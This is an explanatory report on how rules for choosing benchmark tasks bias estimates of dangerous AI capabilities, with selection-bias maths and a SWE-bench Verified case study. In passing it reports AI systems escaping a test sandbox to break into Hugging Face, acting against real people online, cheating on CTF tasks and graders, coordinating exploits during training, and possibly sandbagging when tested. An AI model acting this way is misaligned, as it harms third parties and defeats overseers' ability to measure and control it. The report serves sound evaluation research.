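# How Task Selection Rules Bias Estimates of Dangerous AI Capabilities

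## Dangerous-capability benchmarks and the rules for choosing their tasks

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a set of tasks meant to show whether an AI system could do something that enables serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, helping to make a biological weapon or operating for long periods without human control. A program or a person grades the model's attempts at the tasks, and the headline result is usually the share of tasks solved. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

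AI companies run these tests on their own models, often before release, and outside groups run them too. METR, an American non-profit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests for hacking, chemical and biological misuse, and autonomy. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI recently took a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmarks.

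### What depends on the scores

A company deciding whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, may put its test results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that safety cases often assume that a model probably cannot do harm with a capability it does not show in testing. Safety cases often also assume that milder versions of a capability will turn up in tests before the dangerous version does, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt both assumptions.

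Governments also use scores. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out a plan for capability thresholds, meaning specific abilities that should trigger protective action once a model has them. The institute also planned to test in tiers, starting with automated tests because they take only days. A worrying or surprising result leads to work by human experts, which can take weeks. Under that plan, a misleadingly low automated score can end the inquiry before experts examine the model.

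In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had not released the text, so outsiders could not check how it handles task selection.

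All these decisions concern the target tasks, the full range of real tasks that an attacker, or an AI system acting on its own, would face. Evaluators cannot sample these tasks at random because no complete list exists, many of the tasks are crimes, and, as AISI notes, directly exploring a model's ability to cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous. Instead, evaluators build substitutes and keep only those that meet certain conditions, called inclusion rules or filters. The choice of tasks can make a model's score on the tasks that pass differ from the score it would get on the target tasks, and that difference is selection bias. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate the problem with a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. The model will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attacks are not drawn from it.

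### The life of one task

Evaluators commonly want tasks that a human can complete, that run reliably, that software can score and that suit the model's tools. The tasks should also be neither too easy nor too hard for current models, and safe to run and publish. Two documents set out such rules in detail. METR's *Desiderata* is guidance for outside authors, whom METR offered to pay for tasks in a programme it has since paused. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets the rules for AISI's autonomy tests.

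To see where these rules take effect, suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI agent could steal customer records from a small online shop. The researcher imagines an attack in which the intruder phones the help desk and talks a clerk into resetting a password. The intruder then uses the account to move through the shop's network to a billing server, exploits a flaw there and copies the customer database without setting off an alarm.

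The researcher starts with a written proposal. METR's *Specification* lists what might go into one, including the environment, the agent's instructions and resources, the steps to a solution, an estimate of how long a human would need, and a scoring method. METR then gives feedback on whether the idea is ready to build, so a task can drop out before anyone writes code. The researcher cuts the phone call at this stage. METR is unlikely to accept persuasion tasks, because persuasion is very hard to evaluate objectively, and a person would have to play the clerk in every run. The agent can't attack a real shop either, because METR strictly requires that it do nothing dangerous, illegal or unethical in the real world. The researcher therefore gives the agent a working password and replaces the shop with a copy in an isolated environment.

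The task can also fail while the builder is making that copy. METR prefers tasks that fit on one virtual machine, so the builder reduces the shop's network to a single server. METR also wants a task to behave the same way every time, because otherwise two models' scores might differ only because the task changed. If the billing software relies on an online service that later shuts down, or if an attack on the flaw works only some of the time, the builder must repair the task or abandon it.

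Task choice also depends on the model's tools, which are provided by a scaffold, the software that runs the model step by step through a task. METR favours tasks that an agent can complete through text, such as by writing code or using a command line. A hacking task built around a billing program that responded only to mouse clicks would measure skill with windows and menus more than skill at hacking.

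Tool constraints limit what a model can use in a test, and internet access is the awkward case. METR acknowledges that a real agent would have the internet, but it prefers tasks that don't need a live connection, because websites change and someone may post the solution. Internet access can also be unsafe. When AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test, to match the tools of a real attacker, some of them took sustained action against real people. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most testing.

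Next, a person attempts the task. METR's *Quality Assurance* specifies a tester who is skilled in the field, did not write the task and has the same resources as the agent. A success shows that the task is possible and provides a human baseline, a timed or scored attempt by a person that evaluators can compare with the model's. A failure may mean that the task is broken or just that it is difficult. If the tester gives up on the billing server after ten hours, a builder who cannot tell which is true has good reason to drop the task.

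This trial is expensive for long tasks. METR considers six to eight hours ideal and sets a limit of about 40. Where a full trial is impractical, it accepts a lighter check in which the tester explores the environment, describes an approach, takes hints if necessary and estimates the total time. Black and colleagues require evidence that either a human or a leading model can complete at least one version of the task.

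The trial is also a quality check. For example, the tester might find a copy of the customer database in a public folder, where the agent could read it without attacking anything. The builder can close that loophole and test again, or discard the task if fixing it would take more work than the task is worth.

Then current models try it. If all of them get the records right away, the task no longer separates strong models from weak ones, and a benchmark made up mostly of such tasks is saturated. If every model scores zero, evaluators cannot see progress. NAAIMES is an international network whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises that benchmarks at either extreme are no use for comparing models. Black and colleagues recommend tasks hard enough that models will not saturate them for 12 to 24 months. A model may also refuse to steal records, so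 METR prefers tasks that look harmless. AISI can switch the refusals off, and it tested two OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards for its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Scoring comes last, but it affects how the task is designed from the start. In the original plan, the agent had to copy the database unnoticed, and a security analyst might need hours to judge whether it had. A program can much more easily check whether the agent has found a random string in the database. This change turns the theft into a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a hacking puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string. AISI uses this format extensively, and one attraction is automatic scoring.

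Automatic scoring is cheap and applies the same standard to every model. But NAAIMES warns that it can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". Models can also pass automatically scored tasks by cheating. CAISI found models looking up CTF walkthroughs online, and crashing servers with generic attacks instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Evaluators have to revise or remove tasks that keep producing false successes.

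Even after all this, the task may not be released publicly. A working attack on real billing software could help criminals. A published solution could also end up in the training data of later models, which is why METR asks task authors in its *task template* to keep their code private. AISI stores its autonomy tests in a private repository.

The finished task is to log in with a supplied password, exploit a flaw on one isolated machine and read out a string. Each change had a sensible reason, but the task no longer involves persuasion, a network or any need for stealth. The model's result is therefore only partial evidence of whether it could carry out the theft that the researcher started with.

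Real proposals change in much the same way. METR gives authors examples of unsuitable ideas, each with a version it would rather have:

| Original idea | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw in a live website | Illegal and unethical | Find and fix a flaw in a website on the local machine |
| Get ChatGPT to break its rules through its online interface | The model behind the interface could change at any time | Do the same to an open model running locally |
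| Watch over a large company network and detect an attack | Needs many virtual machines | Work out from the network's logs when and how an attack happened |
| Persuade a person playing a fraud victim to send Bitcoin | Needs a person in every run | Build a phishing site that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange |
| Make a video game for humans | Slow manual scoring | Make a payment system that passes automated tests |

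Some of these replacements stay close to the original task, but the phishing one does not. Making a convincing web page and winning over a wary person are different abilities, and a model could be good at only one of them. An inclusion rule can therefore change what a benchmark covers even when the number of tasks stays the same.

### Why leaving a task out is often right

Evaluators still have reason to exclude some tasks. METR reports that the first version of a task often has bugs. If an important file is missing, every model fails, and the score of zero looks like evidence that the models lack the skill being tested. If the task has a loophole, a model can pass without that skill.

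Broken tasks can also be hazardous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS cites a timeline that begins weeks earlier, when models in training received tasks that were accidentally impossible and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat.

Dropping tasks is a problem when the remaining tasks no longer resemble the target tasks. If a task is dropped because a download link has died, the reason probably has little to do with how well models would have done on it, so the remaining tasks can still represent the whole set. But if evaluators drop tasks because skilled testers could not solve them, the remaining tasks will tend to be easier than the range the evaluators set out to cover.

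### Other errors, and why the direction matters

Scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the choice of tasks. A weak scaffold can hide an ability. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws, and 71% after researchers gave it a better scaffold. A model may deliberately underperform if it recognises a test for dangerous abilities. A model that saw the test answers in training may score higher than it would on unfamiliar tasks. Selection bias would remain even if evaluators measured the model perfectly on every task in the benchmark, because it comes from the tasks the benchmark leaves out.

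If a benchmark's bias makes a model look weaker than it would be on the target tasks, a developer may release it with too few safeguards. If the bias makes the model look stronger, a company or a government may restrict it needlessly, which also does harm. CSIS argues against restricting cyber-capable AI too heavily, because defenders need it. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Missing a catastrophic ability would plausibly do far more harm than delaying a useful product, but even a cautious regulator has to know whether the score is too high or too low.

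Barnett and Thiergart describe evaluations as establishing lower bounds on capability, which is true of a single success because it shows that the model can solve that task. A percentage score, however, can overstate or understate the share of target tasks the model can solve. A model that solves 60% of the tasks in a benchmark might solve a far smaller share of the target tasks if the inclusion rules removed mostly hard ones, or a larger share if they removed tasks that are easy for it.

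## How an inclusion rule changes a score and a trend

The error in such a score depends on the share of tasks the inclusion rules removed and on how differently the model would have done on those tasks than on the ones they kept. A short formula gives this error exactly, and a small change to the formula gives the error in a trend.

### The bias in one score

Suppose evaluators start with a pool of tasks and keep some of them. For each task, let $p$ be the probability that a certain model solves it, and let $S$ be 1 if the evaluators keep the task and 0 if they drop it. Write $E$ for an average over the whole pool. Then $E(p)$ is the model's score on all the tasks, and $E(S)$ is the share kept, $P(S=1)$. The model's score on the kept tasks is $E(Sp)/E(S)$, because multiplying by $S$ turns every dropped task into a zero. The bias is the difference between the two scores:

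$$\frac{E(Sp)}{E(S)} - E(p) = \frac{E(Sp) - E(S)\,E(p)}{E(S)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,p)}{P(S=1)}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(S,p)$, is positive when the evaluators tend to keep tasks that the model is good at, and the benchmark then overstates the model's ability. It is negative when they tend to keep tasks that the model is bad at, and the benchmark then understates that ability. If the choice to keep a task is unrelated to how well the model would do on it, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however many tasks the evaluators drop.

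*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) uses the same identity to study surveys, where $S$ records whether a person answered. The identity is algebraic, so it requires no assumption about why people did or didn't answer.

An equivalent form is easier to calculate with. Let $k$ be the share of tasks kept, $s$ the model's score on them and $d$ its score on the dropped tasks. The score on all tasks is $ks + (1-k)d$, so the bias is $(1-k)(s-d)$. If evaluators drop 40% of the tasks, and the model scores 60 points higher on the kept tasks than on the dropped ones, the benchmark score is 24 points too high.

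A bigger benchmark doesn't fix this. Meng estimates that in one survey before the 2016 US election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. Evaluators can't estimate such a correlation from the kept data alone, because every kept case has $S=1$, so they need some information about what they left out.

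### The bias in a trend

The same formula applies to a trend if $p$ is replaced with the gain $g$, the newer model's success probability on a task minus the older model's. The error in the benchmark's average gain is then $\mathrm{Cov}(S,g)/P(S=1)$, which equals $(1-k)$ times the average gain on the kept tasks minus that on the dropped ones, or $(1-k)\,(E[g \mid S=1] - E[g \mid S=0])$. A filter biases the trend only if the average gain differs between the two groups. For example, a filter that adds ten points to both models' scores doesn't change the measured gain.

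Take a pool of 100 tasks, of which evaluators keep 60, and three successive models:

| Model | 60 kept tasks | 40 dropped tasks | All 100 tasks | Benchmark too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% | 20% | 10 points |
| B | 90% | 30% | 66% | 24 points |
| C | 95% | 80% | 89% | 6 points |

The benchmark overstates the success rates of all three models. It also overstates the improvement from Model A to Model B (60 points on the kept tasks, against 46 on the full pool) but understates the improvement from B to C (5 points, against 23). Anyone who saw only the benchmark would conclude that progress had almost stopped with Model C, even though success on the dropped tasks had risen from 30% to 80%. If the dropped tasks were the harder attacks, the benchmark would be least informative when the models were learning to carry them out.

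*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes this failure as a coverage gap. When few questions lie in some range of difficulty, a model can improve a lot within that range while its score barely changes. The paper proposes measuring the widest gap between neighbouring questions on the difficulty scale, and how far the benchmark's spread of difficulty is from that of the target tasks. The second measure requires an estimate of how hard the target tasks are, which evaluators of dangerous capabilities seldom have.

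This applies to gains measured in percentage points, and other scales behave differently. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If a filter doubled every model's time horizon, the doubling time would stay the same.

### Which way common filters push

Suppose evaluators keep a task only if a human tester completed it. For example, a hacking benchmark might keep only competition puzzles that at least one team solved. This filter tends to leave the easier tasks, so the score will probably be too high. As in the earlier example, early gains will probably look too large and later ones too small, because weak models improve mostly on easier tasks and strong models have little left to gain on them.

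The direction of the bias depends on whether people and models find the same tasks hard. If testers gave up on tasks that were merely tedious, such as searching 50,000 lines of code for one bad line, and those tasks were dropped, a model might do better on them than on the kept ones. The benchmark would then understate the model's ability. Dropping broken tasks creates no bias, since they aren't target tasks.

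Evaluators may also filter on human failure, for example by keeping only biology questions that non-specialists get wrong, so that a high score indicates expertise. This removes easy questions, including some whose answers an attacker would need, so the score probably understates performance on the full range of questions. The trend error also reverses, because the benchmark misses early progress on the easy questions and overstates later progress, once models have nothing more to gain on them.

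A third filter keeps only the tasks that current models fail, usually to delay saturation. This lowers those models' scores almost by definition. It also exaggerates the gain newer models show, because it drops tasks on which they have little room to improve.

Luck adds to the exaggeration. Suppose an old and a new model each have a 50% chance of solving any task in a pool of 100, and evaluators run the old model once and keep only the roughly 50 tasks it failed. The old model's recorded score on those tasks is zero, and the new model will score about 50%, even though it is no better. The old model would also score about 50% if it were run again, so evaluators should at least rerun the model they used for filtering before comparing it with others.

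When a benchmark drops the questions that certain models all answer correctly, scores can fall because the remaining questions are harder for models in general or because they target those models' particular weaknesses. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in the filtering, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the kept questions. Those figures imply that it got about 95% of the dropped questions right, compared with 100% for the seven filtering models. The filter had therefore mostly removed questions that were easy for any comparable model, and it lowered scores by similar amounts for Qwen3.8-27B and the filtering models.

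Stricter filters have lowered scores more. AFLite aims to remove questions with giveaway cues. It trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each question and removes the questions that the classifiers usually get right. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that the language model RoBERTa's scores on two standard language tests fell from over 90% to 66.2% and 77.7% after filtering.

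*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) ran AFLite on four language tests, with 18 different models as the filter. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, on a test where guessing would score about a third. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model. Some instability is expected when all the scores are close to chance, but it would be risky to read much into which model scored higher on a benchmark filtered this way.

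A filter built with a weak model may also have little effect on a strong model's score. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, worked with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answer options without the question and dropped the items it guessed right in at least five of eight tries, so the filter selected on guessing rather than on ordinary failure. This lowered Haiku's score without the question from 38% to 20%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still guessed the right option on 52% of the 8,128 remaining items. Even if GPT-5.6 would have guessed every dropped item, the filter lowered its score by at most 16 points, compared with 18 for Haiku. Evaluators who filter with this year's model and test next year's should expect a similar mismatch.

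### Cleaning only the failures

Filtering on model failure also concentrates faulty questions, because every model fails a question with a wrong answer key. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filtering models left in questions on which human annotators had agreed less. They could not tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Having experts check only the questions that models fail is one-sided cleaning. It removes false failures, where the model was right or the question had no right answer, but leaves false passes, where the model got credit without having the ability.

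Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 tasks. The scorer wrongly fails 10 of those and wrongly passes 10 of the other 30, so the measured score is 70%, which happens to be correct. Auditors then review the 30 recorded failures, find the 10 false ones and correct them. Each correction is right, but the score rises to 80%, 10 points too high, because the 10 false passes are still counted.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. To save effort on four of them, the auditors reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. On three of those four, they traced 148 of the 152 cases they reviewed to faults in the question, the answer key or the grading. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same number.

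On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% as the list shrank from 202 questions to 116. The model had credit for about 95 questions before and 91 after, so the whole rise comes from the shorter list. Removing questions that have no right answer is proper, but the auditors did not check the questions GPT-5.6-Sol had passed for the same faults, so any faulty ones among them stayed in.

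Using one model's failures to choose what to audit may also favour that model. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 31 points on these questions, Claude Fable 5 gained 29, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24. GPT-5.6-Sol gained the most on three of the four benchmarks audited this way, though it may simply be better at physics.

The main finding, that the original scores were far too low, doesn't depend on the one-sided audits. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, Ansari and colleagues did not restrict their review to failures. They repaired 29 problems and dropped only one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The four restricted audits don't show how far the corrected scores overshoot. Checking a random sample of passes as well would measure this with modest extra effort.

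### Bounds that need no assumptions

If evaluators know how many tasks they dropped, they can limit the damage without knowing anything about those tasks. The score on the dropped tasks must lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two extremes into $ks + (1-k)d$ gives the worst-case bounds:

$$ks \;\le\; \text{full score} \;\le\; ks + (1-k)$$

In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, the economist Manski (1989) introduced bounds of this kind for data with missing outcomes. They require no further assumptions for a success rate, because it must lie between 0% and 100%, but they do for the average of a quantity with no limits. Researchers had long believed that data with missing outcomes never supported any conclusions without such assumptions, as *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) explains.

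In the example, Model B scored 90% on the 60% of tasks that were kept, so its full score lies between 54% and 94%. The true figure was 66%. The width of the range is $1-k$, here 40 points, regardless of the score. Running the model more times on the kept tasks makes the 90% more precise but doesn't narrow the range.

Bounds on a gain are wider still. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) gets the lower bound on a difference by subtracting one quantity's upper bound from the other's lower bound, and the upper bound by subtracting the first quantity's lower bound from the other's upper bound. For the change from B to C, the bounds are a loss of 37 points and a gain of 43. It seems safe to assume that a newer model does at least as well as its predecessor on the dropped tasks. The gain from B to C is then between 3 and 43 points, and the gain from A to B is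 between 36 and 76. Even with this assumption, the benchmark results aren't enough to conclude that progress slowed. If A and B had solved none of the dropped tasks and C had solved all of them, the gains would have been 36 points and then 43.

An assumption about the filter's direction helps more with the level. If evaluators are confident that the dropped tasks were no easier for the model than the kept ones, which is plausible when testers failed the dropped tasks, the benchmark score becomes the upper bound. Model B's range then shrinks to 54–90%. If the filter dropped tasks that models found easy, the benchmark score becomes the lower bound.

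Evaluators can count the proposals they rejected, but not the real attacks that nobody proposed, so the bounds usually apply to the pool of candidate tasks. For the full range of target tasks, $k$ is unknown and may be tiny. As $k$ approaches zero, the bounds approach 0% and 100%.

### When reweighting helps

Evaluators can narrow the range further if they know something about each dropped task, such as its topic or estimated length. In a method called reweighting, they sort the whole pool into groups by that feature, take the model's score on the kept tasks in each group, and average those scores, weighting each by its group's share of the pool. This recovers the full score if, within each group, the dropped tasks are as hard for the model as the kept ones. That might be true of tasks dropped because of dead download links, but probably not of tasks dropped because a human tester failed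 them.

Suppose the 100 tasks in the example are half short and half long, and the evaluators kept 40 short tasks and 20 long ones. Model B solves 95% of the kept short tasks and 80% of the kept long ones, or 90% overall. Giving short and long tasks equal weight lowers the estimate to 87.5%, but the true score is 66%. Reweighting removed only 2.5 of the 24 points of bias because the evaluators had dropped the hardest tasks within each group. The kept data could not have revealed this, since, as Manski notes, no data of this kind can refute the assumption behind reweighting. Manski also proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

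Reweighting also fails when a group has no kept tasks. If a benchmark excludes everything that involves persuading a person, it has no persuasion score to reweight. If persuasion tasks make up a tenth of the pool, the bounds stay at least ten points wide, however well reweighting works for the other tasks.

Choosing weights also means choosing what the average should represent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyse METR's 228 software tasks, which are grouped into 79 families of related tasks. The average describes a randomly chosen task if all tasks have equal weight, or a randomly chosen family if all families do. METR uses a compromise between the two. All of these schemes only change how much each task already in the set counts, and Nguyen and Fithian assume without testing that the set represents real work.

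A more ambitious approach is to model the selection. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the bias as a missing term in the outcome equation, gave a simple way to estimate it, and applied the method to women's labour supply. For a benchmark, this would mean estimating from each task's features how likely evaluators were to keep it, then using that estimate to correct the score. The most widely used version assumes that the unobserved influences on selection and outcome follow a normal distribution, and Manski cites several studies whose results were sensitive to that assumption.

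The correction is more believable if something affects whether a task survives but not whether a model can solve it. Evaluators could arrange this by randomly assigning testers a limit of 10 or 20 hours. They could then estimate how models do on tasks that survive only under the longer limit, though not on tasks that testers fail under both.

Running the model on some of the dropped tasks would often be simpler. If Model B solved 3 of 10 chosen at random from the 40, the estimate for the full pool would be 66%, with a margin of error that evaluators could calculate and reduce by testing more tasks. Evaluators can do this for tasks that testers ran out of time on, provided the environment runs and someone can score the result, but not for the phone call to the help desk, which never became a task that a model could attempt.

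## Removing unfair tasks from SWE-bench

In August 2024, OpenAI removed about two-thirds of the tasks from a sample of SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and its GPT-4o model's score doubled. OpenAI also published estimates of how long each task would take a developer, which help separate the effect on the score of dropping unfair tasks from that of keeping easier ones.

### How SWE-bench works

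*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) takes its tasks from the public records of 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, usually a bug report or feature request. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of edits to that code. Software then runs tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and pass on the human developers' fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

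Even the original benchmark was heavily filtered. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then dropped any that caused installation or runtime errors, or that didn't make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the total. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

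OpenAI used SWE-bench for safety reasons. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tracks catastrophic risks from its models, and in 2024 one of the risk categories was model autonomy. A model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key part of the "Medium" level in that category. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that some tasks were close to impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, so the benchmark could make a model look less capable of autonomous work than it was.

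In one such task, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was deprecated, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. A model could make the setting work and still fail the test.

### The 2024 filter

OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for two faults: an issue description that was too vague, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated either fault 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

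The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It admitted that it had probably removed too many, but it wanted to be confident in the ones it kept. From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, it took as many as possible of those that reviewers thought would take over an hour, then chose the rest at random. The resulting set of 500 is called SWE-bench Verified.

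Using Agentless, the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The formula in the previous section implies that it passed about 8% of the removed tasks. Those tasks were much harder to pass than the kept ones, but they weren't all impossible.

### Were the kept tasks simply easier?

The removed tasks tended to be longer than the ones that were kept. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, but only 45 of the 500 Verified tasks (9%) are that long. OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could, so only about 12% of them seem to have passed the review, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. This is plausibly because a bigger change involves more decisions that the issue may leave out but the tests may still check.

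OpenAI therefore compared scores on tasks with similar time estimates. If scores were higher on Verified only because it contained more quick tasks, scores within each time band would have stayed the same. They stayed roughly the same on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier 300-task subset chosen to be easier. On Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two shortest, which contain most of the tasks.

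This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, but tasks in the same band can still differ in difficulty. Reviewers estimated how long each task would take assuming it had no faults, so a vague issue and a clear one could get the same estimate. Vague bug reports are a normal part of software work. A human developer can ask the author of a report what they meant, but the model had no one to ask. Dropping these tasks makes the test fairer but also removes a difficulty that an AI system working alone would face.

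A clear issue may also include too much of the solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a review of 251 patches from one GPT-4 system, which found that the issue text contained the complete solution in about a third of cases. Filtering out vague issues could easily increase the share of such tasks.

### Auditing the tasks that models failed

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of progress, but not all developers reported scores on the full 500 tasks. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* lists 16 tasks that the research group leaves out because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some need network access. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. Leaving out 23 tasks makes the worst-case bounds on the score for all 500 4.6 percentage points wide. That uncertainty was serious by early 2026, because the best score had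 risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. The company selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One such task came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one of them.

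The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) notes that such a sample shows how tasks go wrong, but not how common the faults are in the whole benchmark. The overall rate is 16% if none of the other 362 tasks is faulty, and 89% if all of them are. For overly strict tests, the rate is probably near the low end, since o3 consistently passed those 362 tasks. Even 16% is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed.

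Auditing only failures is also one-sided, because it leaves undeserved passes in place. If a model passed 400 of the 500 tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones, dropping those 82 would raise its score from 80% to 96%. The 2024 review had the same weakness because, as *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out, it measured only whether tests wrongly reject valid patches. Reviewers who noticed that a test was easy to cheat could report this only in a free-form comment.

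OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of cleaning it a second time, and urged other developers to stop too, partly because models had seen some of the answers in training. To test for this, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

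A model's memory matters most when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An equally skilled model that hadn't memorized Django's release notes would probably have failed.

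Scores kept rising after OpenAI withdrew. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% in April 2026. If the model ran on all 500 tasks, it passed 438, including at least 20 of the 82 that OpenAI called faulty. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the developers would do. OpenAI's probes showed that models had seen some of the tasks, but did not measure how many points this added to any score.

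OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. This time OpenAI also looked for lenient tests, which human reviewers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which lenient tests were the most common problem. Auditors are more likely to find such tests in a random sample, because it includes tasks that models pass.

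### How good are the passing patches?

Estimates of how much lenient tests inflate scores on SWE-bench Verified vary widely. At the low end, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites a finding that agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks without fixing the issue, which inflated scores by 2.3%. Wu and colleagues describe an audit in which 68 of 877 passing patches from three systems failed when run against all the tests the projects' developers had written, not just those SWE-bench uses.

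Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further and wrote new tests to catch patches that look right but aren't. These tests rejected about a fifth of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But tougher tests can bring back the original problem of being tied to details of the human fix. Wu and colleagues report that Yu's team found this problem in its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove those tests.

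For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without being told which patches were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the AI results for the maintainers' strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than the scores from automatic testing.

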